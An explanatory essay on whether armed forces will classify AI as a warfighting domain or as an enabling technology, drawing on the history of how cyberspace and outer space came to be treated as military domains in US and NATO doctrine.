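# Whether militaries will treat AI as a warfighting domain or an enabling technology

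## What counts as a warfighting domain

A warfighting domain is a sphere in which armed forces fight and for which they organise, train and equip. The United States and NATO recognise five: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The list has grown with technology. Seebeck (2019), in *Why the fifth domain is different*, counts two domains in the time of Thucydides, a third once aircraft fought over the fronts of the First World War, and a fourth after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Cyberspace became the fifth in the 2010s.

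Most inventions that changed war never became warfighting domains. Electricity powers every headquarters, radar and warship, yet no country has an electricity force or claims to fight in an electricity domain. Electricity is an enabling technology, meaning that it improves activities in every domain without being a domain or force of its own. When a new technology becomes important in war, armed forces either make it a domain or use it across the existing ones, and they now face that choice with artificial intelligence. The label matters partly because, as Seebeck remarks, people in defence expect money to follow it.

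### The five definitions

Michael Kreuzer, a US Air Force officer who teaches at Air University, set the official American definitions side by side in *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain* (The Strategy Bridge, 2021). The definitions below are slightly shortened.

| Domain | US military definition |
| --- | --- |
| Land | "The area of the Earth's surface ending at the high-water mark" |
| Maritime | Oceans, seas, bays, estuaries, islands and coastal areas, with the airspace above them |
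| Air | The atmosphere, from the surface up "to the altitude where its effects upon operations become negligible" |
| Space | Everything above that altitude |
| Cyberspace | The "interdependent networks of information technology infrastructures" and the data they hold, from the internet and telecoms networks to computers and the processors built into other machines |

The first four domains are defined by rough physical boundaries. Land and sea overlap along the coast, a jet over the Pacific is in the air and maritime domains at once, and there is no exact height at which the atmosphere stops mattering. US Space Command, which runs American military operations in orbit, has an area of responsibility that starts 100 kilometres above sea level, according to *FM 3-0* (2022), the U.S. Army's main manual on operations. The Army and the Air Force have also argued over where the land domain ends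 and the air domain begins when both services are firing at targets deep behind the front. But these disputes are all about where to draw lines through fixed physical space.

The fifth definition is closer to a list of equipment, and the list changes whenever engineers connect something new. Kreuzer points out that in the 1990s the internet looked like a separate and distant place. Now networks run through remotely piloted aircraft, satellite controls and foot soldiers' tracking devices. If nobody can say what lies outside cyberspace, Kreuzer argues, the term does not mark off a sphere of war the way "land" or "sea" does. On this view, cyberspace is a metaphor that helps people picture fast communication between computers.

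Seebeck accepts cyberspace as a domain but considers it different in kind from land, sea, air and space. Armed forces have to adapt to the natural conditions of those four, whereas people built cyberspace and can reshape it. Technology companies, often foreign ones, now do most of the building, and they follow commercial interests rather than those of any defence ministry. Much the same is true of AI.

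### A recent word

The use of "domain" for a sphere of warfare, such as land or sea, is about a quarter of a century old. Erik Heftye, a retired Air Force officer, traced the term's history in The Strategy Bridge in 2017. The usual term in earlier texts was "dimension". Congress used no general term in the National Security Act of 1947, when it set up departments for the Army, the Navy and the Air Force and stated the aim of forming "an efficient team of land, naval, and air forces".

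The newer vocabulary came from planning papers by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of the most senior US officers. *Joint Vision 2010*, published in 1996, still described attacking "cross-dimensionally". Four years later, *Joint Vision 2020* called for American forces to be free to operate in "all domains", which it listed as space, sea, land, air and information. Cyberspace later replaced information on the list. A 2005 concept paper used a looser scheme, adding "virtual" domains (information and cyber) and "human" ones (cognitive, moral and social) to the four physical domains. The next version, in 2009, returned to a plain list of five, which has remained in use.

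Heftye thinks the word "domain" did some harm. It shares a root with "dominion" and "dominance", from the Latin for property, and it came into use after the Cold War, when American planners were writing about "full-spectrum dominance". Ownership makes sense on land, but nobody owns the high seas or outer space, where states mostly want access. The connotation carried over into policy, as when the Air Force announced in 2007 that fighting in cyberspace meant dominating it.

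For most of this period the Pentagon had no official definition of "domain". Donnelly and Farley (2018) complained that this forced them to borrow from other thinkers. The November 2021 public edition of the Department of Defense dictionary still had no entry for the word. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* page lists a newer edition, dated December 2025, but according to their *DoD Terminology Program*, only holders of a government access card can open the full dictionary, so the public cannot check whether the Pentagon has since defined the word.

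The Army's FM 3-0, in its 2022 edition, defines a domain as "a physically defined portion of an operational environment" that calls for "a unique set of warfighting capabilities and skills". Land operations require mastery of terrain and ground manoeuvre, while cyberspace operations require mastery of digital systems and computer code. Cyberspace meets the requirement for distinct skills much more clearly than the requirement for a physical place, since the Army itself describes it as "a manmade network of networks" that runs through the other four domains. FM 3-0 nonetheless says that every domain is "inherently physical", presumably because the servers, cables and radio links have to be somewhere. This wording is from 2022, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), as updated in December 2025, cites a March 2025 edition of the manual.

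NATO has used the term differently from the United States. In 2018 Donnelly and Farley found that the alliance's planners were using "domain" for an adversary's political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information systems. In July 2022 NATO agreed on a definition of "operational domain", which is quoted in *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain*, an article on military doctrine. It defines the term as "a specified sphere of capabilities and activities" that forces can apply where they plan and conduct operations, and a note lists five such domains: maritime, land, air, space and cyberspace. NATO now treats physical surroundings separately, and the annex on the subject in its *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) has one section on environments and another on operational domains. The United States has pressed for something closer to its own scheme.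 In a formal reservation to NATO's doctrine on cyberspace operations, it recommended recognising four physical domains and one, cyberspace, within the information environment.

The difference in wording matters for AI. Software is not a physically defined portion of anything, so the Army's definition seems to exclude AI unless data centres count. AI could pass as a sphere of capabilities and activities under NATO's definition, but so could medicine or logistics. That definition excludes very little, and in practice only the five listed domains count.

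National lists vary as well. Spain has added a cognitive domain, meaning the contest over how people think and decide, for a total of six. Switzerland, a NATO partner but not a member, has seven because it counts information and the electromagnetic spectrum (the radio waves and other radiation that forces use to communicate, detect and jam) as separate domains. Britain includes the spectrum in a "cyber and electromagnetic domain". France keeps the five as *milieux* and puts information and the spectrum in a second class, *champs* (fields), which do not have their own command structures. Kreuzer quotes the Pentagon's position that the spectrum is not a separate domain because it is inseparable from the existing ones.

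Four governments have thus classified the same radio waves in four different ways, and physics cannot explain the differences. *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain* attributes them to politics. It argues that because every NATO member has to approve the alliance's definitions, they reflect what the members could agree on and offer little theoretical basis for judging a new candidate. Scholars have proposed stricter tests, such as whether a force can control the proposed domain, but armed forces have not adopted any of them as binding.

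### Services and combatant commands

Domain status has much of its effect through organisations, which in the United States are of two kinds, services and combatant commands. The services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit, train and equip forces. A combatant command is a headquarters under a four-star officer that employs those forces. For example, the Navy buys a destroyer and trains its crew, but the head of Indo-Pacific Command directs the ship's operations when it deploys to the western Pacific.

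Congress made this division of labour explicit in the Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the act was meant to prevent further military fiascos by clearly separating the roles of service chiefs and operational commanders. The classified Unified Command Plan assigns missions to the combatant commands. Some cover a region, such as Indo-Pacific Command, and others a function, such as Cyber Command. The Pentagon reviews the plan every two years.

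Military services correspond only loosely to domains. Each service trains its leaders to be experts in a primary domain, but none has a domain to itself. The Army operates helicopters and watercraft, and the Navy flies aircraft. Regional commanders use forces from every domain. Some commands have no domain at all. Special operations forces, for example, have a combatant command, although special operations is not considered a place. They draw specialists from the services and work on land, at sea and in the air as the mission requires.

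Kreuzer would organise cyber operations on that model. Calling cyberspace a domain implies that it should have its own service, as land has the Army and the sea has the Navy, and Kreuzer considers that the wrong answer to a problem that runs through every service. Even readers who disagree can accept that a new field of military activity can get a service, a combatant command, both or neither, and that the word "domain" influences the choice without settling it. Rank is a large part of what is at stake because, as the CSIS researchers observe, the more senior the officer in charge of an issue, the easier it is to argue for a share of the budget.

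### The kinds of AI that armed forces use

Military "artificial intelligence" covers several different kinds of software. The most established is probably image recognition. Engineers train a program on many labelled pictures until it can pick out vehicles, ships or missile launchers in new drone and satellite footage, which spares analysts many hours of looking through footage that contains nothing of interest.

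A decision-support system sorts information or proposes options, such as supply routes or targets, for a human to decide on. Its inputs often include image recognition results, intercepted communications and field reports.

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. An agent is a language model with access to tools such as search, databases and other software, which let it carry out tasks with many steps, such as gathering reports, comparing them and drafting a plan. The CSIS study used a language model as a planning aid on a small scale, though not as a full agent. The researchers gave a model more than 600 texts on military history, deterrence, Chinese strategy and other subjects, and asked it to redesign the Unified Command Plan. They ran the exercise four times with different sets of texts. Its plans repeatedly merged cyber, space and electronic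 warfare into one command, whereas the United States has recently tended to add new commands. The researchers said they wanted "productive hallucinations", and the model's criticisms of the current plan largely matched the debate in the studies they had supplied. The exercise is therefore decent evidence that planners can use such a model to generate options, but much weaker evidence that the options are good.

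An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar that switches on below it, which does not require very advanced AI. More capable software lets such a weapon find a wider range of targets on its own.

These categories overlap. The same recognition program is decision support when it puts a box around a tank on an analyst's screen, and part of an autonomous weapon when it sits in a drone that attacks whatever is in the box. The difference is whether a person acts on the output. This overlap is a large part of why AI is hard to classify. It looks like an enabling technology, much like electricity, when it is in the software of every headquarters, and like a new type of force when it is in a fleet of drones. The computing centres and trained models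 behind both are strategic assets that a state may want to defend or attack. Calling AI a domain adds the claim that armed forces will fight in it as they fight at sea or in orbit.

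## How cyberspace became a domain

Cyberspace is the nearest precedent for AI, because both are man-made and used in every other kind of military activity. American strategy papers and manuals gradually adopted the label "domain" for it over about two decades, with some reversals. For several years, official documents contradicted one another on whether cyberspace was a domain.

### From information warfare to cyberspace

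In 1992 the Pentagon issued a classified directive titled "Information Warfare". Kelley (2008), in *Cyberspace Domain*, a student paper at the US Army War College, considers it one of the earliest official attempts to give the subject a framework and credits it with marking out a new "battlespace". The services followed with their own versions. The Air Force published a white paper in 1996 and then a doctrine document covering both offense and defense. The Army preferred the term "information operations", by which it meant getting its commanders the information they needed and keeping the enemy from getting the same. These documents described an activity, and nobody yet had to decide whether it took place in a separate domain.

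Civilians were already talking about computer networks as a place, though with very different politics. William Gibson's fiction popularized the word "cyberspace" in the 1980s. In 1996 the essayist John Perry Barlow wrote a declaration of independence for cyberspace, telling governments they had no sovereignty there. Scientific American's *What Is War in the Digital Realm?* describes Barlow's cyberspace as a political utopia where people could escape state authority.

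*Joint Vision 2020* listed information as a domain in 2000, and the military's joint manual on operations did the same in 2001. According to Kelley, this started an intense debate. The services had too many competing interests to agree on what an information domain was, and a later edition of the manual demoted information to an "environment". By then, the 2004 *National Military Strategy* had named cyberspace, alongside air, land, sea and space, as a domain in which American forces must be able to operate.

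The fullest early case for calling cyberspace a domain is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *National Military Strategy for Cyberspace Operations* (2006), a secret document that the government later partly declassified. In its March 2006 guidance, the Pentagon had asked only for a plan for "securing cyberspace", but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs widened the plan to cover all operations, including attacks. The final version set a goal of "military strategic superiority in cyberspace".

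The drafters knew that joint doctrine recognised four domains and an information environment, and that the military dictionary still defined cyberspace as a "notional environment" in which digital information moves over networks. They called it a domain anyway, because doing so "establishes a foundation to understand and define its place in military operations". This reason is one of convenience and doesn't depend on cyberspace resembling land or sea. The drafters listed several differences. Cyberspace is man-made and needs constant upkeep, as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami showed when it destroyed communications on the ground. It is also the only domain whose underlying structure people can reconfigure. Critics in the following decade built much of their case on points that the Joint Chiefs had already conceded.

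The Air Force was the first service to try to take charge of the new domain. It added cyberspace to its mission statement and then, in November 2006, set up a provisional Air Force Cyber Command, according to Butler's *Refocusing Cyber Warfare Thought* (2013). Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne suggested that freedom of cyberspace might in time become a principle like freedom of the seas, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Wynne Raises Cyber Battle Flag*. "Cyberspace is a warfighting domain," Lani Kass, who directed the Air Force's cyberspace task force, told the magazine for *War in the Third Domain* in 2007. Kass insisted that it was neither a mission nor a technique, and that it was about more than computers.

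The 2006 definition of cyberspace suited the Air Force because it described a domain characterised by "the use of electronics and the electromagnetic spectrum", which could include radio, radar and jamming, all familiar Air Force work. Air Force Cyber Command printed the definition at the front of its *Strategic Vision*.

On 12 May 2008 Gordon England, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, replaced the earlier definition with a 28-word one that called cyberspace "a global domain within the information environment" made up of interdependent networks. The official dictionary later kept this wording. The new definition left out the electromagnetic spectrum. It also settled the older quarrel by treating cyberspace as a domain and information as an environment. Infowarrior's *26 Years After Gibson, Pentagon Defines 'Cyberspace'*, a mailing-list copy of a Wired report, noted that the definition did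 not quite fit the Air Force's view of the new battlefield. Fifteen months later the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Definition of Cyberspace Operations* (2009) gave every service and combatant command a common term for what forces do in cyberspace.

### The public announcement

In 2008 someone put an infected flash drive into an American military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Its malicious code spread through the networks of US Central Command, including classified ones. Deputy Secretary of Defense Lynn disclosed the incident two years later in Foreign Affairs. His article, *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010), blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever. SecurityWeek's *Defense Department's Cyberwar Credibility Gap* reported that some technology pundits found it hard to believe the breach had happened as Lynn described.

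Well into the article, Lynn wrote that the Pentagon had "formally recognized cyberspace as a new domain of warfare", but the press paid more attention to the flash drive. Inside Defense reported that, on a call with defence bloggers, Lynn tried to draw attention to the new strategy's "five pillars", the first of which was recognising the domain. The timing was also unclear, because in October 2010 a news story carried by Central Command described the Pentagon as ready to add cyberspace to its domains, as though it had not yet done so.

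Lynn argued that cyberspace had become as critical to military operations as land, sea, air and space, so the military had to be able to defend it and operate in it, and the Pentagon needed "an appropriate organizational structure" to do so. He made this argument publicly after the decision it supported. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had ordered the creation of that structure, US Cyber Command, in June 2009, and it had begun work in May 2010. The domain label predated both the decision and the argument, having been in strategy documents for six years.

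The article also shows that one official can describe a technology in several ways at once. Lynn wrote that information technology "enables almost everything the U.S. military does", from supply to intelligence, a description that fits an enabling technology. A few lines later he called it "a national strategic asset in its own right". He called cyberspace, which consists largely of the same equipment, a domain of warfare. Lynn did not treat these descriptions as conflicting, but only the description of cyberspace as a domain came with an argument for a new four-star command.

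The Pentagon published its first cyberspace strategy in July 2011. Its first initiative was to treat cyberspace as an "operational domain", for which the department would organise, train and equip forces as it does for the others. "Operational" is milder than Lynn's "of warfare", and the department presented the strategy mildly too. Lynn said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid militarising cyberspace and that the emphasis was on denying attackers any benefit, according to International Business Times' *Pentagon to treat cyberspace as operational domain*. But he reserved the right to answer a serious cyberattack with a proportional military response under the laws of armed conflict, as the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Issues Cyber Strategy* reported. The plan extended beyond military networks to include work with the Department of Homeland Security to protect the power grid, transport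 and the financial system, according to the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Releases First Strategy for Operating in Cyberspace*.

NATO adopted the category in 2016, which extended it from the United States to most of its main allies.

### Branch's explanation

*What's in a Name?* (International Organization, 2020), by the political scientist Jordan Branch, gives the most developed account of why the label stuck and what effect it had. Branch proposes the term "foundational metaphor" for a comparison that people make just by using a label, without stating it. When an official warns of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", the comparison is obvious and sceptics can dispute it. When the same official refers to "the cyberspace domain", the comparison is part of the name. Listeners who accept the name also accept part of the comparison, often without noticing, and even opponents have to use the term to take part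 in the discussion.

The word "cyberspace" suggests that the internet is somewhere people can go, and "domain" classes it with land, sea, air and outer space as a place where armed forces fight. Together, the words liken networks to territory, which prompts questions people already ask about territory, such as who controls it, where its borders are and which forces should defend it.

Official texts from the period are full of this language. The Joint Chiefs wrote in 2006 that American reliance on cyberspace gave adversaries an "avenue of approach", an Army term for an attacker's route to an objective. They also recommended reasoning by analogy, by considering how traditional missions might apply in cyberspace. Lynn described the flash-drive code as a "digital beachhead" and warned against hiding behind "a Maginot Line of firewalls". In the same article, he also used nonmilitary language,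 calling routine security measures "computer hygiene" and suggesting that international norms might have to follow the model of public health or law enforcement. If the main metaphor had been disease, a health ministry would have been a more natural model for the lead agency than a combatant command.

Branch traces the term through American military strategy and doctrine, looking at when it appeared, how it became established and who used it in disputes. The sources include declassified documents, congressional testimony, and officials' articles and memoirs. Branch identifies two institutional consequences from them.

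Calling cyberspace a domain supports a larger role for the military in cybersecurity as a whole. Most networks are civilian, and the Department of Homeland Security had the lead in protecting them. That arrangement looks normal if networks are infrastructure, like bridges or water mains, but if they are part of a domain of war, it seems odd for the armed forces to defend only their own systems. The 2006 strategy contains a strong version of this argument. The Joint Chiefs acknowledged the responsibilities of other departments, but wrote that only the Pentagon conducts military operations to defend cyberspace, and that when a vital national interest was at stake, the national defence mission would take priority even over the military's support for civilian agencies. Civilian officials recognised what this implied, and in February 2011 Jane Holl Lute and Bruce McConnell of Homeland Security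 argued in a Wired opinion piece that cyberspace was not a war zone.

The other consequence was inside the Pentagon, where supporters of a joint command used the domain framework to argue for US Cyber Command. Regional commanders use forces from several services in every domain, and England's 2008 definition described a "global domain" of networks that all of the services own and depend on. Both were reasons to put a headquarters above the services. The Air Force had been the keenest to call cyberspace a domain, but without the electromagnetic spectrum in the definition, it had less of a special claim. Its cyber force, the 24th Air Force, became one of four service components that the new command oversaw, alongside those of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps.

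Branch claims only that the metaphor made some arguments easier to win and some outcomes more likely, without determining any of them. Branch also grants that intrusions into American networks created the pressure to act. Strategists were calling cyberspace a domain four years before the flash drive breach, so that breach cannot explain the word, which gives the theory some support. Earlier breaches might explain it, however. Kelley counts 40,000 malicious attacks on Defense Department computers in 2001 alone and describes a campaign of intrusions from China in 2003.

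A simpler explanation is that the Pentagon had no other way to organize and fund its cyber work. In a critical blog post, *Why the U.S. Will Lose A War In Cyberspace*, Carr (2011) attributes the decision to "organizational necessity", because the department budgets and assigns contracts by domain. Kreuzer similarly writes in The Strategy Bridge that the United States has "worked to shoehorn" cyber into the most prestigious category so that it would receive money and priority. On this account, officials chose the word because it served their interests, and the metaphor was largely a by-product.

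The two explanations fit together fairly well. Budget habits may explain why officials chose the word "domain", and Branch's theory explains how the word affected later arguments. We can't compare this history with one in which the United States suffered the same intrusions but called the problem infrastructure protection. Still, the record suggests that the word mattered most in supporting the claim that the armed forces had a role well beyond their own networks. Some kind of military cyber headquarters was likely under any name, because intruders had broken into military networks.

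### The case against the label

Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, made the best-known objection in *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain* (2012). Libicki argues that treating cyberspace as the new high ground is the wrong way to think about it and about what armed forces can do there. The reasoning he disputes, which had become common, was that forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space would all be severely handicapped without their networks, so whoever controls cyberspace will control the other domains.

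Everybody accepts that cyberspace is man-made. For Libicki, the important consequence is that it is "highly malleable by its owners, hence its defenders". An army has to defend a valley as it is, but the owner of a network decides which machines connect to it, what software they run and who may log in. An intruder can only use openings that the system offers, such as a programming error, a weak password or a careless employee, and loses that route when the owner closes the opening. On this view, defending a network is mostly engineering and upkeep, and a commander who thinks in terms of seizing and holding ground will look for the solution in the wrong place.

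*Deciphering Cyberpower* (2011) adds that there is only one air and one sea, but people can build any number of cyberspaces. Controlling one network gives an attacker no control over a separate one, so "superiority in cyberspace", the goal the Joint Chiefs set in 2006, is hard to define.

If Libicki is right, a warfighting label should lead armed forces to undervalue maintenance, and there is some evidence that military culture undervalued it. *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021), a history of the military's cyber specialists, finds that officers readily accepted work against specific threats as warfighting. The military was slow to see password management and software patching, which fell mainly to communications units, as warfighting of any kind. But the history goes back to 1967, so the bias is older than the domain label. The label may have strengthened that bias, or it may have helped network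 defenders claim to be warriors too.

In *Rethinking the Cyber Domain and Deterrence*, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning (2015) responds directly to Libicki, arguing that people made the other domains too. Without boats there would be no maritime domain, and without rockets and satellites no space domain. Armies fight among roads, bridges and cities that people built. She adds that cyberspace has a natural component, since all its signals travel as electromagnetic waves, which obey the laws of physics.

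Denning also thinks cyberspace is much less malleable than Libicki supposes. Engineers had been trying for years to move the internet to a new version of its basic addressing system, yet in May 2014 over 96 percent of traffic to Google's servers still used the old one. Many power and water plants run on old software with almost no security, and their operators hesitate to patch it for fear of breaking something. Military purchases of new technology often take five to ten years.

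Denning's evidence on malleability is a stronger reply to Libicki than the point about boats. Libicki's argument depends on who can change the terrain, and ships gave navies access to the sea without letting them change it. The addressing example concerns the whole internet, which has no single owner, but the power plants and the military own their systems and still change them slowly. Lynn's figures support Denning on this, since the Pentagon took 81 months on average to get a new computer system running after first funding it. An owner who needs almost seven years to replace a system has to defend the existing one in the meantime, much as a commander in a valley has to defend the terrain as it is. Libicki's argument therefore holds best for owners who can change their systems quickly, which the Pentagon could not do.

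Kreuzer's objection, published in The Strategy Bridge a decade after the first strategy, is about organisation. Kreuzer proposes defining a domain as a sphere whose physical characteristics require their own doctrine, organisations and equipment. Fighting at sea requires ships, and fighting in orbit requires dealing with orbital mechanics, so each justifies a separate kind of force. Only land, sea, air and space meet this definition. Kreuzer puts information, human thinking and the electromagnetic spectrum in a second category, "layers", which run through all four domains. A third category contains cyber operations, intelligence and special operations, which all aim to produce an effect, often in places their own side doesn't control. Kreuzer would model cyber operations on special operations.

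Kreuzer does not mean this as a demotion, and complains that the domain label puts cyber in "too small a box". The proposal would give cyber and special operations permanent representation at undersecretary of defence level and a status close to that of a service. Kreuzer also argues that the hard questions about cyber resemble those of intelligence work more than those of naval or air warfare. One such question is how far armed forces should go in defending a private company whose servers are abroad.

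Other critics have the opposite worry, that a military category restricts the United States too much. *Untying Our Hands* (Priechenfried, 2017), a thesis by a Marine officer, accepts that the approach helped with resources but notes that domestic and international law limit the use of military power. It proposes treating cyber as a separate instrument of national power, legally distinct from armed attack. If the thesis is right, the domain label expanded the military's role but also brought legal limits.

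Defenders of the label mostly argue that it is useful. Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general who had directed both the National Security Agency and the CIA, wrote in *The Future of Things "Cyber"* (2011) that the concept was "liberating" for planning operations. Officers already know what to ask about a domain, such as which forces they need, how to train them and what the enemy might do, and they can start on those questions before anyone has settled the theory. In *Making Strategic Sense of Cyber Power* (2013), the strategist Colin Gray accepts cyberspace as the "fifth geography of war" and also calls it an "important enabler", so he treats the two labels as compatible.

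Hayden also had doubts. He noted that people had created this domain and could change its geography, and that anything that happens in it also changes something in someone's physical space. He asked whether these differences were large enough to require new doctrine, and reported that some US government officials saw the domain label as a clever way to hide unanswered questions of sovereignty. Ships can fight on the high seas without entering anyone's territory, but a cyber operation usually involves computers inside some country, and as Lynn had pointed out, attackers often work through hijacked servers in neutral countries. Hayden said these officials wanted the sovereignty questions answered before they would support the full use of American cyber capabilities.

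## How outer space became a domain

Satellites began as an enabling technology, and space later became a warfighting domain. That makes space the closest precedent for a similar change in AI's status. For about fifty years, armed forces used satellites mainly to support troops, ships and aircraft on Earth. *Joint Vision 2020* listed space as a domain in 2000, but American officials did not regularly call it a "warfighting domain" until after 2014.

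### Satellites in support

Cold War satellites watched for missile launches, took photographs, carried messages and later helped ships and aircraft find their positions. Nuclear forces relied on them heavily. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, said in a speech (*Integrating and Normalizing Space for the Warfighter*, 2017) that the nuclear mission is impossible without space because it starts with missile warning and with the links that let the commander reach the president.

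Officers knew early on that an enemy could attack these satellites. Everett Dolman worked as an intelligence analyst at the original US Space Command in the 1980s and 1990s. He recalls in *Space Is a Warfighting Domain* (2022) that in the command's war games, the team playing the enemy often knocked out most American capability in orbit within a few hours. The American team hit back from the air and sea, and Dolman helped keep a list of launch sites, tracking stations and factories for it to strike. Planners therefore expected to lose satellites in a war and intended to respond on Earth.

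Lambakis (2021), in *Space as a Warfighting Domain*, dates the change of view much earlier, to the 1970s, when American officials were discussing how to counter threatening satellites. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences partly in orbit, took the idea further. In 1985 the United States destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile launched from a fighter jet. But Lambakis also complains that in 2021 nobody had yet properly authorised the use of force in space or provided enough money for the weapons, which suggests that the early interest did not become settled policy.

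The 1991 Gulf War made the value of satellites obvious. *Space as a War-fighting Domain* (Thompson, Gagnon and McLeod, 2018), an article by three Air Force officers, reports that GPS gave coalition forces precise navigation even though the system was still incomplete. Airmen also adapted data from satellites designed to detect a nuclear attack so they could locate Iraqi Scud missiles and warn of incoming ones. The writer Arthur C. Clarke called the conflict the first space war, although satellites only supported the fighting on the ground and in the air. The Air Force then sent teams to teach regional commanders about space and opened a space division at its weapons school. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, satellites let crews in the United States fly drones overseas and let commanders track their own units across the battlefield.

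Officials also warned the services not to rely on satellites that might fail them in a bigger war. Dolman thinks this advice backfired, because a service that had to fight just as well without satellites had little reason to pay for them. The services depended on satellites anyway, and Dolman writes that in twenty years of exercises, American operations stopped whenever the organisers switched off space support.

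### The Rumsfeld commission

Congress ordered a review of military space organisation in 1999. Militarist Monitor's *Rumsfeld Space Commission* quotes the senator behind it, Bob Smith, complaining that defence budgets repeatedly shortchanged space and that people without a space background were promoted ahead of space officers.

Donald Rumsfeld chaired the Commission to Assess United States National Security Space Management and Organization until his nomination as Secretary of Defense in December 2000. The commission published its unanimous report the following month. It argued that the United States depended on space more than any other country, that this dependence made American satellites attractive targets, and that the country risked a "Space Pearl Harbor".

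The report gave good evidence that the United States depended on satellites. In 1998 the failure of a single satellite, Galaxy IV, shut down 80 percent of American pagers. In early 2000 the government lost all information from several satellites for three hours because of a computer fault on the ground. But both failures were accidents, and the third warning sign on the commission's list was a Chinese news agency report that China's military was developing ways to defeat the United States in a space-based war.

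The commissioners argued from history that an attack was coming. Air, land and sea had all seen conflict, they wrote, so conflict in space was a "virtual certainty". Three cases are a weak basis for certainty, and the argument does not establish when the conflict would come. But the argument lasted, and in Gizmodo, Joan Johnson-Freese of the Naval War College credits Rumsfeld's use of it with making space war a serious part of American policy discussions.

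The commission also criticized the Air Force, which held about 85 percent of the Pentagon's space budget. Many people believed that the service treated space "solely as a supporting capability" for air operations. The commissioners wanted to open the top space command to officers who were not Air Force flyers, and to give the president the option of putting weapons in orbit. They suggested that a Space Corps within the Air Force might be appropriate in the medium term, possibly followed by a separate military department.

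The case for treating space as a place to fight was largely complete by January 2001, more than a decade before official language reflected it. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq probably contributed to the delay, since neither enemy could reach a satellite in orbit.

### Missiles against satellites

On 11 January 2007 China launched a missile that struck one of its own retired weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, about 865 kilometres up. The collision, at roughly 8 kilometres per second, produced more than 3,500 trackable fragments, according to Orbital Radar's *Fengyun-1C ASAT Test (2007)*. It was the largest debris cloud in history. The air at that height is too thin to slow the fragments quickly, so some will stay in orbit for decades or longer, and each one moves fast enough to wreck a satellite.

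Three other countries have destroyed satellites of their own in this way. The United States shot down a failing spy satellite in February 2008, saying its fuel could endanger people on the ground. India carried out a test in March 2019. Both targets were in low orbits, from which most debris falls fairly soon. On 15 November 2021 Russia hit Cosmos 1408, a derelict Soviet intelligence satellite (NASA, *Orbital Debris Quarterly News*, 2022). That test added more than 1,500 pieces of debris, according to The Washington Times (2026). Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026), an annual survey of anti-satellite weapons, lists 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from the four countries' tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

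The launch that did most to change American policy was a Chinese one in May 2013, though it hit nothing. China described it as a science mission, and the rocket nearly reached geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites circle at the speed of the Earth's rotation. Important American security satellites operate there, and officials had considered them safe because so few countries could reach them. Johnson-Freese, in *Stopping The Slide Towards A War In Space*, says that the launch triggered the Pentagon's 2014 Space Strategic Portfolio Review, whose findings reached the White House. She objects that the review involved only the military and intelligence agencies, leaving out NASA and the commercial space companies.

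### The change in official language

American officials began to talk differently about space after the 2014 review. Hyten, who then led Air Force Space Command, told *60 Minutes* in April 2015 that the United States would use its right of self-defence in space, adding, "I'm not NASA." Around then, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force was changing its thinking about space as a warfighting domain.

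By April 2017 Hyten, who was then running Strategic Command, had renamed a "Doctrine and Tactics Forum" the Joint Space Warfighting Forum because, he explained, people talk about whatever is in the title. Ten years earlier, "the warfighter" had meant someone in a war zone who used satellite services, but now it also meant the people operating the satellites. Hyten wanted the military to treat space as "a normal domain" because treating it as special had led to too much secrecy and left too many decisions to very senior people. The command chose a Navy helicopter pilot as lead writer of the new joint manual on space operations because he would not see space as special.

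Political leaders soon adopted the same language. "Space is like any other domain of war," Defense Secretary Jim Mattis said in January 2018, according to Space.com's *Pentagon Space Posture*. In March the White House announced a strategy recognising that "our competitors and adversaries have turned space into a warfighting domain". This wording let the government call space a warfighting domain while blaming other countries for making it one. The next administration used similar wording. In January 2024 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that China and Russia wanted to make space a warfighting domain, while the United States was committed to deterrence, as Space.com reported in *Space is now 'most essential' domain for US military, Pentagon says*.

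On 20 November 2019, NATO's foreign ministers chose a milder term, recognising space as an "operational domain". For example, this would allow planners to ask member states for services such as hours of satellite communications (NATO, 2019). Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said the alliance had no intention of putting weapons in space. A Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman still said, "Such statements cause alarm," as reported in TASS's *Russia to closely monitor NATO's activity in space*.

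American terminology for space moved from "supporting domain" to "operational domain" to "warfighting domain", according to The Strategist's *Every country should understand space as a warfighting domain* (2026). The article reports that NATO and Australia still used "operational domain" in May 2026, and it urges other countries to adopt "warfighting domain".

### Dependence, threats and institutional interest

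Officials worried about satellites because American forces depended on them. That dependence cannot explain when officials began calling space a domain, because it already existed in the war games of the 1980s.

The Chinese launches fit the timing better. The 2013 launch led to the 2014 review, and the new language followed within a year or two. The 2007 test fits less well, because it destroyed a satellite but brought no comparable change in vocabulary. The most likely reason is that the 2007 weapon reached 865 kilometres, where it threatened many useful satellites, while the 2013 launch came close to geosynchronous orbit, which holds some of the satellites that matter most in a nuclear crisis.

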